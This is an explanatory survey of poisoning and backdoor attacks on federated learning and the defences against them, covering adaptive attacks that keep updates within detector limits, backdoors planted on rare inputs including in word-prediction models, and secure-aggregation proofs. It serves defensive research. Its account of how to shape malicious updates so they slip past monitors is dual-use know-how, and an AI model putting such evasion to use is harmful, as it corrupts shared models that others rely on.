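Iglewicz and Hoaglin advise recording every outlier with its cause, even when the cause is a simple mistake, because such mistakes tend to recur. In shared training, a record also lets someone check a decision later. Janardhan and colleagues log the participant, the round, the version of the rules, a hash that identifies the exact update, the scores, the change in trust, the decision and the final weight. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the chain.

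A log does not let a participant appeal a flag, and their framework has no procedure for appeals. A fair procedure would at least tell the participant which score exceeded which limit, let it submit evidence, and have someone other than the person who set the limit decide. A hospital might show that it had changed its scanner, or rerun the disputed training under supervision, starting from the stored shared model. If the rerun produces a similar update, the hospital probably followed the program, but its data could still be wrong.

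Explaining a decision also helps attackers. A participant who learns that its score was 3.2 and the limit 2.9 knows how much to hold back next time. Alharbi and colleagues offer an option in which the server sends suspects a shared model with a little noise added, so that they can't tell they have been flagged. But an honest participant who doesn't know about a flag can't contest it. One compromise is to keep temporary reductions in weight secret but explain every quarantine or ban. Appeals are hardly practical for phones, so the server should use only responses that end with the round.

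### Returning under a new identity

A ban works only if the participant cannot register again under a new identity. Under the weighting formula above, an attacker with a trust of 0.35 has a factor of 0.38, while a newcomer with a trust of 0.5 has a factor of 0.53, so the attacker would gain about 40 per cent in weight by re-registering. An attacker in quarantine would gain more, going from no weight to 70 per cent of the weight of an established honest participant.

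A new identity also resets the flag count. An attacker that the server flags in one round out of ten has only an 18 per cent chance of collecting five flags in 30 rounds, so it could usually avoid the limit by changing identity every 30 rounds. The server could start newcomers at 0.35, so that an attacker with reduced weight gains no advantage from a new identity, but honest newcomers would then have only half the influence of established participants. Hospitals that have signed contracts cannot easily rejoin under another name. Where anyone can join, the operator has to make new identities hard to obtain or limit the combined influence of all newcomers.

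### Honest participants with unusual data

Wrongful exclusion falls mainly on participants whose data differ from the rest. Janardhan and colleagues tested their server in five runs, each with ten honest participants who held different data. By the final round, the server had quarantined 15 of the 50, four for repeated anomalies and 11 because their own measurements of fairness or explanations did not match the server's. The framework treats such a mismatch as falsified evidence, even though these participants were honest. The server had also reduced the weight of another 26 for unequal treatment of men and women, so it had acted against 41 of the 50.

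Exclusion can also make the next false alarm more likely. If the server leaves out a children's hospital, the shared model learns less about children. The hospital's next honest update then has to correct more, so it is longer and more unusual. In the basic version of SD-CSFL, flagged participants stop receiving the new shared model. They keep training from an older one and may drift further from the group, although the server can readmit them if their scores return to the accepted range.

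An operator can look for this problem by measuring the false positive rate for each participant as well as the average. If a few participants receive most of the flags, a person should examine their cases before the server applies a lasting penalty. Separate limits for different kinds of hospital would help, but each kind needs its own record of at least 19 honest scores to set a false positive rate of 5 per cent. An attacker might also claim to belong to the group with the loosest limit. Before permanently excluding a participant, the operator can test the shared model with and without that participant's updates on the kind of patients the participant treats. If accuracy for those patients falls sharply when the updates are removed, the updates were probably useful.

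For ordinary data analysis, Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend keeping outliers whose cause remains unclear, even when they look like errors, and using statistics that such values barely affect. Their advice does not address deliberate deception, so a server can follow it only within limits. While someone investigates an unexplained update, the server can clip it and include it in the round at a reduced weight. This lets an honest hospital keep contributing while limiting the damage an attacker can do.

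## Testing a detector against attackers who know it

Researchers usually test a detector against published attacks, most of which weren't designed with that detector in mind. Real attackers can read about the detector and adjust their updates until they pass. This is called an *adaptive attack*, and recall measured without one is probably an overestimate.

### Why crude attacks say little

Suppose that the anomaly scores of honest updates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the server flags any score above 3. An attacker who reverses its update and triples its length might score about 10. The server would catch this attack almost every time with a limit of 2, 3 or 7, so the test doesn't help to choose between them. A subtler attack can distinguish a good detector from a poor one, because scores that average 2, with the same spread, would exceed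 a limit of 2 half of the time, a limit of 3 in 16 per cent of rounds, and a limit of 7 almost never.

Crude attacks still belong in a test, because many defences fail even against them. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the accuracy of CIFAR-10 models, averaged over all the defences, was 71 per cent without an attack, 50 per cent when attackers sent random noise, and 54 per cent when they reversed the signs of their updates. The subtler "A Little is Enough" attack lowered accuracy only to 70 per cent, partly because its standard formula shifted the malicious updates too little for this dataset. Random noise is therefore useful for ruling out poor defences, though passing this test is only weak evidence that a defence can be trusted.

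The ranking of attacks also depends on how similar the participants' data are. The next table gives average accuracy across the defences on MNIST, in per cent, when participants took one training step per round:

| Attack | Even data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 94 |
| Random noise | 58 | 66 |
| Reversed signs | 52 | 42 |
| A Little is Enough | 89 | 32 |
| Min-Max | 87 | 28 |

The last two attacks are the most harmful in the table when the data is uneven, because honest updates are then farther apart and a larger attack can stay within their spread. A tester who used only even data would conclude that these attacks are nearly harmless.

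### What adaptive attacks keep normal

Most subtle attacks keep one measurable quantity within the honest range and do as much harm as that allows. They can be grouped by the quantity:

| Quantity kept normal | Example | Scores it makes unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of each parameter | A Little is Enough | Median, trimmed mean |
| Distance to other updates | Min-Max, Min-Sum | Krum, distance from the median |
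| Length | Edge-case backdoor | Norm clipping |
| Direction | Adaptive model replacement | Cosine similarity |
| Validation accuracy | Most backdoors | Loss on trusted data |
| Distance from a forecast | Attack on FLDetector | FLDetector's suspicion score |

Min-Sum is a variant of Min-Max that limits the sum of the squared distances to honest updates instead of the largest distance.

Small shifts are enough because they add up over many parameters. Suppose a model has $d$ parameters and honest updates vary around their mean with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each. An attacker who shifts every parameter by a fraction $z$ of that standard deviation ends up at a distance of

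$$\sqrt{d\,(z\sigma)^2} = z\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$$

from the honest mean. With a million parameters, $\sigma = 0.001$ and $z = 0.25$, the distance is 0.25. This is 250 times the standard deviation of a single parameter, although no single parameter looks unusual.

A distance-based detector also misses this, because honest noise adds up in the same way. A typical honest update is $\sigma\sqrt{d} = 1$ from the mean, four times as far as the attacker's. Two honest updates are about 1.41 apart, while the attacker's update is about 1.03 from each of them. Krum, which selects the update with the closest neighbours, would therefore tend to select the attacker's.

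The harm builds up because the attackers push in the same direction every round. If ten of 50 participants make this shift, they move a plain average by 0.05 per round. Honest noise moves it by about 0.13, but in a random direction each round. If nothing pulls the model back, after 100 rounds the attackers' pushes add up to 5 and the noise to about 1.3.

An update can also be close to the honest mean and still point in the wrong direction. Suppose that late in training the honest mean has a length of 0.1, while honest updates still lie about 1 away from it. An update of the same length as the mean but in the opposite direction is only 0.2 from it. Zhang and colleagues include an attack, Inner Product Manipulation, that exploits this gap in the guarantees of distance-based rules.

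An attack that keeps one quantity normal often makes another abnormal. In the example with a million parameters, the malicious updates would be much shorter than honest ones if honest updates had little in common, and colluders who all sent the same update would look suspiciously alike. A server that checked length and similarity as well as distance could catch them. A tester should then assume that the attacker also knows about these checks, and measure how much harm the attacker can still do while passing them all.

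### Weaknesses in published tests

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers that propose defences and identified six common weaknesses in how their authors had tested them:

| Weakness | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Tests only on MNIST | about 30% |
| Evenly distributed data | about 50% |
| A slow training algorithm | about 40% |
| No test at the scale of phones | 76% |
| Only simple attacks | about 40% |
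| No results for individual participants | 96% |

Most of these weaknesses make a defence look better than it is. The slow algorithm, in which each participant takes a single step per round, instead exaggerates the attack, because it gives attackers more rounds in which to do damage. This can make a defence seem more necessary than it would be with faster training.

Khan and colleagues measured how much these choices matter by retesting three defences: the trimmed mean, FLDetector, which compares each update with a forecast, and FedRecover, which rebuilds a model after an attack. In most of the tests, 20 per cent of participants were malicious. With the trimmed mean and ordinary federated averaging, an attack lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on MNIST but by as much as 50 per cent on CIFAR-10. A researcher who used only MNIST would have concluded that the trimmed mean had stopped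 the attack.

The way researchers divide a dataset among simulated participants also affects the results. One common method gives everyone about the same number of examples, usually with some from every class. Another, based on the Dirichlet distribution, gives participants very different amounts of data and leaves some without certain classes. Khan and colleagues found this second method closer to real data. On Fashion-MNIST, at the most uneven setting of each method, the trimmed mean reached 84 per cent accuracy with the first method and 86 per cent with the second when there was no attack. Under the same attack, accuracy was 75 per cent with the first and 59 per cent with the second. A stronger attack lowered accuracy with the second method to 51 per cent.

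FLDetector found every attacker on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without flagging anyone honest, even after Khan and colleagues had added small errors to the images or labels. On FEMNIST, which contains handwriting from thousands of real people, it flagged nobody at all. They then designed an adaptive attack that keeps each malicious update close to FLDetector's own forecast. These are the results with 20 per cent of participants malicious:

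| Dataset | One step per round: false positives / recall | Federated averaging: false positives / recall |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45% / 0% | 1% / 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 62% / 70% | 6% / 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% / 67% | 17% / 33% |
| FEMNIST | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

In the first MNIST test, with 100 participants, FLDetector would have removed 36 of the 80 honest ones and none of the 20 attackers. This is worse than having no detector, because the attackers' share of the participants would rise from 20 to 31 per cent.

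Detection errors also affect FedRecover, which needs a list of the attackers before it can rebuild a model. On FEMNIST, where accuracy was 82 per cent without an attack, the rebuilt model reached 67 per cent when the list missed 30 per cent of attackers and wrongly included 30 per cent of honest participants. FedRecover worked well on MNIST, where it raised accuracy from 80 to 91 per cent, 1 point below the original. It remained 11 points below the original on FEMNIST and 19 points below on CIFAR-10. In one comparison, retraining from the beginning for 40 rounds gave about 80 per cent accuracy, while FedRecover reached about 76 per cent with the same number of real updates from participants.

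Khan and colleagues tested only three defences, which they chose to represent different approaches rather than to rank the field. Their results still show that a defence can go from near-perfect to useless when the dataset or the attack changes.

### How defences cope with uneven data

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark covers many more defences. They tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets, with two training algorithms and two levels of heterogeneity, which makes 2,040 combinations. Their software, FLPoison, supports FedSGD, FedAvg and FedOpt, but the main experiments use only FedSGD and FedOpt. Participants take one step per round in FedSGD, while in FedOpt they train for longer and the server treats the average of their changes as a gradient. The experiments set the server's learning rate to 1, which makes FedOpt work much like FedAvg with equal weights.

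The next table shows average accuracy under attacks that manipulate updates, in per cent. Each entry gives the result with even data, then with uneven data:

| Defence | MNIST, FedSGD | CIFAR-10, FedSGD | CIFAR-10, FedOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71 / 47 | 57 / 51 | 64 / 57 |
| Krum | 70 / 46 | 66 / 44 | 74 / 58 |
| Median | 92 / 52 | 71 / 61 | 72 / 71 |
| FLAME | 94 / 55 | 75 / 52 | 75 / 68 |
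| DnC | 95 / 66 | 75 / 52 | 77 / 75 |
| FLTrust | 95 / 88 | 75 / 69 | 73 / 71 |

FLTrust was the only defence in the table that held up well in all three columns. With uneven data and FedSGD, FLAME and DnC did barely better than a plain average on CIFAR-10. However, FLTrust had the advantage of trusted data from the same distribution as the participants' data, which a real server may be unable to obtain.

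Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for uneven data. This seems too strong, since the median, DnC and FLTrust each lost 2 points or less in the last column. But the benchmark included only one level of unevenness, a moderate one, so it can't show at what level these defences would fail.

Resistance to one kind of attack also doesn't imply resistance to another. On CIFAR-10, attacks aimed at particular labels or triggers succeeded 46 per cent of the time on average against FLTrust, compared with 58 per cent against plain averaging. They succeeded 9 per cent of the time against Krum and Multi-Krum, and 18 per cent against FLAME. With uneven data and FedSGD, though, the model was less accurate under these attacks with Krum (45 per cent) than with plain averaging (55 per cent).

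Averages can also make a defence look safer than it is. Its worst result is more informative, because an attacker will choose the attack that works best. Across the defences on CIFAR-10, for example, one of the targeted attacks succeeded 5 per cent of the time and another 74 per cent.

### How many attackers are realistic

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that earlier experiments with untargeted attacks greatly overstate the danger to deployed systems, because 20 to 50 per cent of the participants were malicious. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, 25 per cent would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider at most 0.1 per cent realistic for attackers who only poison data, and at most 0.01 per cent for those who manipulate updates.

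They base these limits mainly on cost. An attacker who wants to manipulate updates has to break into each phone, or buy phones for about $25 each and modify them, and then evade security software. The attacker also needs engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Anyone with that much access to other people's phones could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. Someone inside the company that makes the app might reach a larger share of the phones, but could probably also control the server, in which case no detector on the server would help.

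With these small shares, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested existing attacks and stronger ones of their own. They measured accuracy under plain averaging on FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase, a dataset of shopping records:

| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data (0.1%) | Manipulated updates (0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

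When the server used a robust rule instead, accuracy fell by less than 1 point in most settings, even with 1 per cent of participants malicious. Norm clipping, which is simple and takes little compute, did as well as more complicated rules. Limiting how many examples each participant could contribute also defended effectively against poisoned data.

Shejwalkar and colleagues seem too generous in calling plain averaging "highly robust" based on these results. Elsewhere, they say a fall from 85 to between 78 and 82 per cent on FEMNIST is significant for a commercial service, because it would affect many users and the provider might never notice. By that standard, the 10-point loss that 0.01 per cent of participants caused on FEMNIST is serious. The evidence supports their case for clipping much better than their case for plain averaging without a defence.

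Khan and colleagues later tested the argument on a larger scale, with a word-prediction model and 342,477 users of the website Stack Overflow. An attack by 20 per cent of users did considerable damage under plain averaging. Small groups of attackers had no effect, although the paper gives the limit as 5 per cent in one sentence and 2 per cent in another. Even 2 per cent would be almost 7,000 devices. This is stronger support for plain averaging than the original study offered, but the two studies share two authors, so the later one isn't an entirely independent check.

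Zhang and colleagues object that Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only small numbers of attackers, leaving the effect of larger groups unclear. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the service already prevents attackers from creating fake accounts in bulk. That is reasonable for a phone maker but harder to ensure where anyone can join, so large groups are more plausible there. Their percentages also don't carry over to institutions, since one compromised hospital out of ten already makes the malicious share 10 per cent. Among institutions, Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective, even against plain averaging. They argued, rather than showed by experiment, that contracts and professionally maintained software make manipulated updates unlikely.

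Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks, which is the most important gap in their work. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that a few attackers can successfully plant a backdoor if it affects only rare inputs. In one test, the attackers taught a CIFAR-10 classifier to label one airline's planes as trucks. The standard dataset contains no pictures of those planes, so honest participants had no data that would correct the error.

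Wang and colleagues report successful backdoor attacks on five tasks, including image classification and word prediction, when between 0.5 and 1 per cent of participants were malicious. Attackers who controlled their own software and tuned their updates got past norm clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, a rule based on the geometric median, and a little added noise. Krum strengthened the attack, because once it selects a malicious update, that update replaces the whole average. In the image task, attackers who could only poison data failed against Krum and Multi-Krum but succeeded against clipping and the geometric median. The backdoors became weaker when honest participants also had correctly labelled pictures of the planes targeted by the attack, but they still worked fairly well when honest participants held half of these pictures.

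The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because they consider different shares of attackers. Wang and colleagues' smallest share is five times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for poisoned data, and 50 times their limit for manipulated updates. In the tests of defences, one attacker took part in every tenth round. The image task had ten participants per round, so attackers sent 1 per cent of its updates. At a share of 0.01 per cent, an attacker would appear about once in 1,000 such rounds, and its backdoor might fade in between. However, Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor in a word-prediction model with about 0.01 per cent of participants, though the server used plain averaging.

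Clipping updates is probably enough to defend training across phones against untargeted attacks if the provider can prevent fake accounts. Nobody has shown that it is enough against backdoors on rare inputs. Neither the small shares of attackers in these experiments nor the results apply to training among a handful of institutions or in a project open to strangers.

### What theory says about finding backdoors

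Wang and colleagues also prove that finding a backdoor in a finished model is *NP-hard*. A method that always did this quickly could also quickly solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method, and most computer scientists think none exists.

The proof starts from one of these problems, 3-SAT, which is to decide whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula built from groups of three variables. Wang and colleagues show how to turn such a formula into a neural network of moderate size. Finding an input on which this network differs from a reference function amounts to finding a combination that satisfies the formula. A formula with 100 variables has about $10^{30}$ combinations, too many to check one by one.

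The NP-hardness result holds even when the defender has the reference function, which gives the correct answer for every possible input. No real server has such a function. But other features of the result make it less relevant to practice. The defender has to decide whether the model matches the reference exactly on every input whose values lie between 0 and 1, including meaningless static. Honest models also make mistakes, so a perfect test of this kind would reject them too. NP-hardness concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that the backdoors attackers actually plant are hard to find. Finally, the theorem is about inspecting a finished model, while a server in federated learning may also know who sent each update and when.

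Some detectors search for a backdoor by following gradients, which show how a small change to an input would affect the model's output. Wang and colleagues describe two networks that agree except in a tiny region of the input space. Outside that region, both networks output zero and have zero gradients, so a search that starts there has no gradient to follow.

Suppose the networks differ only on pictures whose average brightness is above three quarters of the maximum. If each of a picture's $n$ pixels is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the probability that the picture is this bright is at most $e^{-n/8}$. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, that is below one in $10^{42}$. (The paper's proof sketch puts the boundary at one half, but about half of all random pictures would exceed that, so the argument needs a higher value.) Real pictures aren't random static, though, and a few overexposed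 photographs might be enough to reveal this backdoor. The result therefore shows a weakness of random search more than a limit on all detectors.

Their third theorem links backdoors to *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make a model answer wrongly. Suppose that alterations smaller than $\varepsilon$ can make a fully connected network give the attacker's answers on $m$ chosen inputs. Under certain conditions, a change to the weights of a single layer then produces the same answers on the unaltered inputs and leaves the answers on all other examples in a given set unchanged. The size of this weight change is at most

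$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{m}}{\rho} ,$$

where $\rho$ measures how distinctly the layer represents the examples. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $m = 100$ and $\rho = 2$, the change is no larger than 0.5. A model that is easy to fool with small alterations can therefore also contain a backdoor that requires only a small change to its weights, and researchers have not found a general cure for adversarial examples.

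The main condition is that no example's representation in that layer is a linear combination of the others. The layer must therefore have at least as many units as examples, so a layer of 1,000 units can't meet the condition for the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The theorem shows that a suitable weight change exists, but not that an attacker could produce it while honest participants keep training the model, or that the required updates would look normal.

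These results rule out a general guarantee that a model contains no backdoor, just as the lower bound for uneven data rules out a perfect aggregation rule. They don't rule out a useful detector, but experiments are still needed to find out how well a particular detector works against plausible attackers.

### A test procedure

The following procedure would avoid most of the problems described above:

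1. **Define the attacker.** The tester should specify whether the attacker controls only its data or also its software, whether it sees other participants' updates, and whether it can return under a new identity. Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish eight combinations of access, knowledge and timing for untargeted attacks, and consider only two practical for phones. One attacker poisons its data once, before training, without seeing the model. The other controls the device and adapts in every round. The tester should begin with a realistic share of attackers and raise it until the detector fails. With ten hospitals, the lowest possible share is 10 per cent.

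2. **Choose datasets on which the attack works.** If plain averaging survives an attack, the test can't show that the detector stopped it. At least one dataset should come already divided by person, as FEMNIST and the Stack Overflow data do.

3. **Vary the heterogeneity.** Three levels, from even to very uneven, would show whether performance declines gradually or collapses. The tester should also report how many examples and classes each participant has, since two methods of dividing the data can produce very different results.

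4. **Run the detector without an attack.** This measures false positives and the loss of accuracy. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 with uneven data and no attackers, accuracy was 86.6 per cent with plain averaging or norm clipping, 84.2 with the median and 46.9 with Krum. Even if the detector flags none of 300 independent honest updates, its false positive rate could still be as high as 1 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). Updates from the same participant are not independent, so the test needs many participants as well as many rounds.

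5. **Fix the threshold before the attacks begin.** The tester should set it using honest runs that play no further part in the test. Rival detectors should have the same false positive rate, because otherwise the one that flags more participants may appear to have better recall simply for that reason.

6. **Let the attacker adapt.** For each quantity that the detector scores, there should be an attack that keeps it within the limit, followed by one that keeps all of them within their limits at once. The attacker should know the threshold. Crude attacks and copied updates belong in the test too, and the report should give the worst result as well as the average. Norm clipping should be one of the comparisons, since a complicated detector that does no better has little to recommend it.

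7. **Start some attacks late.** The attacker should begin in the first round in some runs, and halfway through or near the end in others. An early attack tests whether it can corrupt the detector's record of normal behaviour. A late one tests whether a participant can exploit a good reputation, and a backdoor planted late also has less time to fade before training ends.

8. **Measure false positives for each group.** The overall rate isn't enough, because false alarms often fall on the same few participants. Wang and colleagues offer a good model for such a test. They gave ten honest participants correctly labelled pictures of the planes that the attacker was mislabelling, and Krum never selected an update from any of the ten. Accuracy needs the same treatment. When Khan and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 with ten times as many examples of one class as of each other class, its overall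 accuracy under attack was 48 per cent, but the average over classes was only 27 per cent.

9. **Repeat everything with different random seeds.** The seed determines which participants are malicious, who takes part in each round and how the model starts. If a detector stops a backdoor in all of five runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, again at 95 per cent confidence. After 20 successful runs, the upper limit is 14 per cent.

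## Detecting bad updates when the server cannot see them individually

Almost every detector described so far has to read each participant's update, which can expose that participant's data. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites attacks that reconstruct private training data from the gradients participants send. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the updates, but it also hides a malicious update among the honest ones.

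### How masks hide an update

Suppose three participants want to add up their updates to one parameter, which are 2, −1 and 4. They calculate with remainders after division by 100, and count results above 50 as negative, so 71 stands for −29. Each pair first agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts:

| Participant | Update | Masks | Number sent |
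|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +37, +81 | 20 |
| B | −1 | −37, +52 | 14 |
| C | 4 | −81, −52 | 71 |

The server adds 20, 14 and 71 to get 105, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 100. This is the correct sum of the updates because each mask is added once and subtracted once. The separate numbers reveal nothing else about the updates, since different masks could have produced the same numbers from any updates with that sum.

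If C is malicious and uses −30 instead of 4, it sends 37. The sum is now −29, but 37 looks no more suspicious than 71 did.

The protocol must also handle participants who drop out. Without C's message, the server gets 20 + 14 = 34 instead of 1, because the masks shared with C no longer cancel. Participants give one another pieces of their mask keys in advance, so those who remain can help the server remove the leftover 33.

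A series of sums can still reveal individual updates. If one participant misses a round and little else changes, the difference between that round's sum and the previous one is roughly that participant's update. *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and Karthikeyan, 2025) cites research showing that a server can infer participants' data this way unless the groups of participants are chosen carefully. It also cites an attack in which the server sends different models to different participants. Participants can detect this by comparing hashes (short fingerprints) of the models they received.

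### Proofs that an update is short enough

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove a statement about a hidden number without revealing the number. In RoFL, a system by Lycklama and colleagues, each participant sends a *commitment* to every parameter of its update. A commitment hides a value but prevents the participant from changing it later, and the server can add commitments together without opening them. The participant then uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that every value, or the length of the whole update, is within a limit.

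A proof of length alone would be unsafe because of the remainders. In the example with 100, the square of 10 leaves a remainder of 0, so an update with a value of 10 would seem to have zero length. RoFL therefore also requires a proof that each value is small enough to prevent this.

In the earlier five-update example, such a limit would stop the hostile E but not the subtler E′. Honest software shortens its update to fit the limit before generating a proof, so a failed proof almost certainly means that the software is broken or malicious. Few detectors produce such reliable flags. But an attacker can also shorten its update to pass the check, and the server then learns nothing more about that update.

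The proofs are slow to produce and check. For a model with 262,000 parameters, a participant needed about 155 seconds to produce them on a fast machine and about 500 on a slower one. The server needed about 20 seconds to check each participant's proofs. RoFL can save time by checking only a random sample of values, which the server picks after the participant has committed to all of them. For limits on individual values, this cut the participant's time from 154 seconds to 9.

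Lycklama and colleagues assume that a harmful update exceeds the limit in at least 0.5 per cent of its parameters. Checking about 3,700 randomly chosen parameters would then miss it less than once in 100 million times. But if an attacker changed only ten parameters, the same number of checks would miss all ten 87 per cent of the time. Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) object to this kind of sampling in *ACORN* because one or a few very large values can corrupt a model. Sampling also cannot enforce a limit on an update's length, because a single unchecked value could exploit the remainders.

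ACORN checks every value and needs much less communication, because a participant can commit to a whole update with only 256 bits. Its proofs for 250,000 values took a participant less than 80 seconds on an ordinary laptop. The table compares the data each participant sends in a round with 1,000 participants and 262,000 parameters, when up to 5 per cent drop out or misbehave:

| Method | Data per participant |
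|---|---|
| Update sent openly | 0.7 MB |
| Secure aggregation without proofs | 1.03 MB |
| RoFL | more than 51 MB |
| ACORN-detect | 1.03 MB |
| ACORN-robust | 1.35 MB |

ACORN-detect abandons the round if anyone cheats, so one attacker can stop training. ACORN-robust identifies the cheaters and removes their updates from the sum, but this requires many exchanges of messages. If a third of participants may drop out or misbehave, it also needs 14 MB per participant.

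Armadillo, a system by Ma and colleagues, takes three exchanges, compared with 9 to 13 for ACORN-robust. Each participant encrypts its update with its own key and divides the key among a committee of other participants (512 in the main tests). The server sums the encrypted updates whose proofs are valid, and each committee member sums its pieces of the keys for those updates. The server can then decrypt only the total.

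In simulations with 1,000 participants, a round of aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds with Armadillo and at least 203 to 341 seconds with ACORN-robust. Most of the difference was time spent waiting for slow devices. ACORN-robust's developers had not implemented it, so Ma and colleagues estimated how much computation it needed. Both systems protect privacy against a server that tries to learn what it can from the messages, but only if the server follows the protocol.

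The tests also used small models. A participant needed 15 seconds of computation for a model with about 16,000 parameters. At the same rate, a model with 11 million parameters would take almost three hours per round. Ma and colleagues consider large language models outside Armadillo's scope.

### What a limit on length stops

Lycklama and colleagues also tested which backdoors a length limit prevents. They used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with one malicious participant among the 30 or 40 in a round. Participants reported the lengths of their updates, and the server set the limit at 1.5 times the median. These reports don't need proofs, because the median is robust to a minority of false ones.

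The limit stopped attackers who took part in only one round. When an attacker took part in every round and targeted common inputs, such as ordinary 7s, the backdoor succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. With rare inputs, such as 7s written in the European style, it succeeded 50 per cent of the time after 75 rounds. The corresponding attack on CIFAR-10 took 500 rounds. Common pictures also worked as rare inputs when the attacker added an artificial pattern to them.

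Lycklama and colleagues consider such persistent attacks unlikely with phones, because an attacker would have to control more than 1 per cent of all devices to take part often enough. Hospitals usually take part in every round, so length proofs protect them less against backdoors, even though hospitals can handle the computation more easily.

### Proofs of other tests

Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *EIFFeL*, allow any validity test that consists of additions and multiplications with public parameters. One example is a minimum cosine $c$ between an update $u$ and a public reference $v$. If $c$ is positive, the test can avoid square roots and division by requiring

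$$u \cdot v \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad (u \cdot v)^2 \ge c^2\,\|u\|^2\,\|v\|^2 .$$

With $v = (1, 0)$ and $c = 0.5$, E fails the first condition. E′ passes both, since 0.64 is greater than 0.17.

Participants check one another using *secret sharing*, which divides a number into pieces that reveal nothing until enough of them come together. For example, someone can hide the number 5 in the line $5 + 3x$ by giving three others its values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two can work out the line and recover the 5. If the slope is random and the arithmetic uses remainders, one piece alone reveals nothing. EIFFeL uses curves instead of lines, so that even all the attackers together have too few pieces. In each round, a participant

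1. runs the test on its own update and records the inputs and result of every multiplication,
2. encodes these records in three polynomials $f$, $g$ and $h$, where $h = f \cdot g$ if every multiplication is correct, and
3. sends the other participants pieces of its update and of $h$.

The others use their pieces to check that $h = f \cdot g$ at one random point and that the test's final result is "valid". Different polynomials agree at only a few points, so a false calculation almost never passes. The participants then add their pieces of the valid updates, and the server recovers the sum of the updates from these totals. An error-correcting code lets the server ignore false pieces as long as fewer than about a third of participants are malicious (at most 32 out of 100, or two out of ten).

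With 100 participants, 10 per cent of them poisoning the model, EIFFeL trained an MNIST classifier to the same accuracy as attack-free training, at 2.4 seconds per round. Communication limits its use more than computation. Bell and colleagues put the communication at 94 MB per participant for 100 participants and only 10,000 parameters, and this amount grows with the square of the number of participants. For 1,000 participants and 262,000 parameters, they extrapolate 240 GB per participant. By the same scaling, ten hospitals training an 11-million-parameter model would each send about 1 GB per round, which is feasible.

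Because the test is public, an attacker can test an update and adjust it until it passes. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also assume that all honest updates are valid, since an honest participant whose update would fail has no reason to take part. A hospital with unusual patients might therefore drop out, and its absence would not count as a false positive.

Dividing the work among several servers makes proofs more efficient, but participants must then trust the servers not to collude. Lycklama and colleagues report, based on conversations with companies, that organisations have struggled to set up such arrangements. In *SCIF*, Su, Bangalore and colleagues say that existing systems of this kind, such as Prio and Elsa, mainly guarantee privacy when a server is malicious, not the validity of the inputs.

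### Sums of small random groups

Instead of requiring proofs, the server can run secure aggregation separately in small random groups and compare the group sums. As with bucketing, averaging dilutes an attack. In a group of ten, an attacker whose update is three standard deviations from the honest mean shifts the group's average by less than one standard deviation of the group averages.

Regrouping participants every round helps the server find an attacker if the same participants return. After ten rounds, the average result of the attacker's groups would be about three standard deviations from normal, assuming independent noise. But the server would also have 1,000 group sums from the same 1,000 participants. If their updates changed little between rounds, it could come close to solving for each participant's update, which would expose honest participants too. Most phones take part too rarely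 for the server to identify attackers or recover individual updates this way.

### Detectors inside trusted hardware

Trusted execution environments allow the widest choice of detectors, because a program inside them can read every update while the operator can't. The program can run Krum or FLAME, or compare updates with those from earlier rounds, and release only the new shared model. It needs no proof for each parameter, so the amount of computation should depend mainly on the detector.

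Google's keyboard system already trains on phones' encrypted data inside such hardware. The program could calculate an update from each phone's data and score it, or check the examples directly for false data.

This arrangement requires trust in the maker of the processor and in whoever reviews the program. The hardware can prove which program ran, but not that its threshold is reasonable. Letting outsiders read the program also lets attackers read it. Even the list of flagged phones reveals something about their data, for example that one owner writes unusual text. The program can avoid this by excluding updates without reporting whose they were, but then nobody can investigate or appeal an exclusion.

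### Testing the combined model

Even with ordinary secure aggregation, the server receives the new shared model and can test it before accepting it, for example by measuring its loss on trusted data. In a method called BaFFLe, randomly selected participants instead test the model on their own data. They compare its errors with those of recently accepted models and vote on whether the change looks suspicious. If enough participants object, the server rejects the round.

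BaFFLe needs no access to individual updates, and the participants' combined data is more varied than a small trusted set. But like a trusted set, their data may lack examples of the kind an attacker targets, especially if there are few testers. Malicious testers can also vote to accept a bad model or reject a good one, so the number of votes required has to allow for both.

Rejecting a round doesn't identify the attacker. In the earlier example of one malicious phone in 1,000, most rounds include an attacker, so a server that correctly rejected every such round would lose most of its training without finding out which phones to exclude.

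### Which detectors remain

The arrangements leave very different sets of detectors available:

| Arrangement | Detectors that still work | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation alone | Tests of the combined model | Suitable test data |
| Length proofs | Limits on length and on single values | A well-chosen limit |
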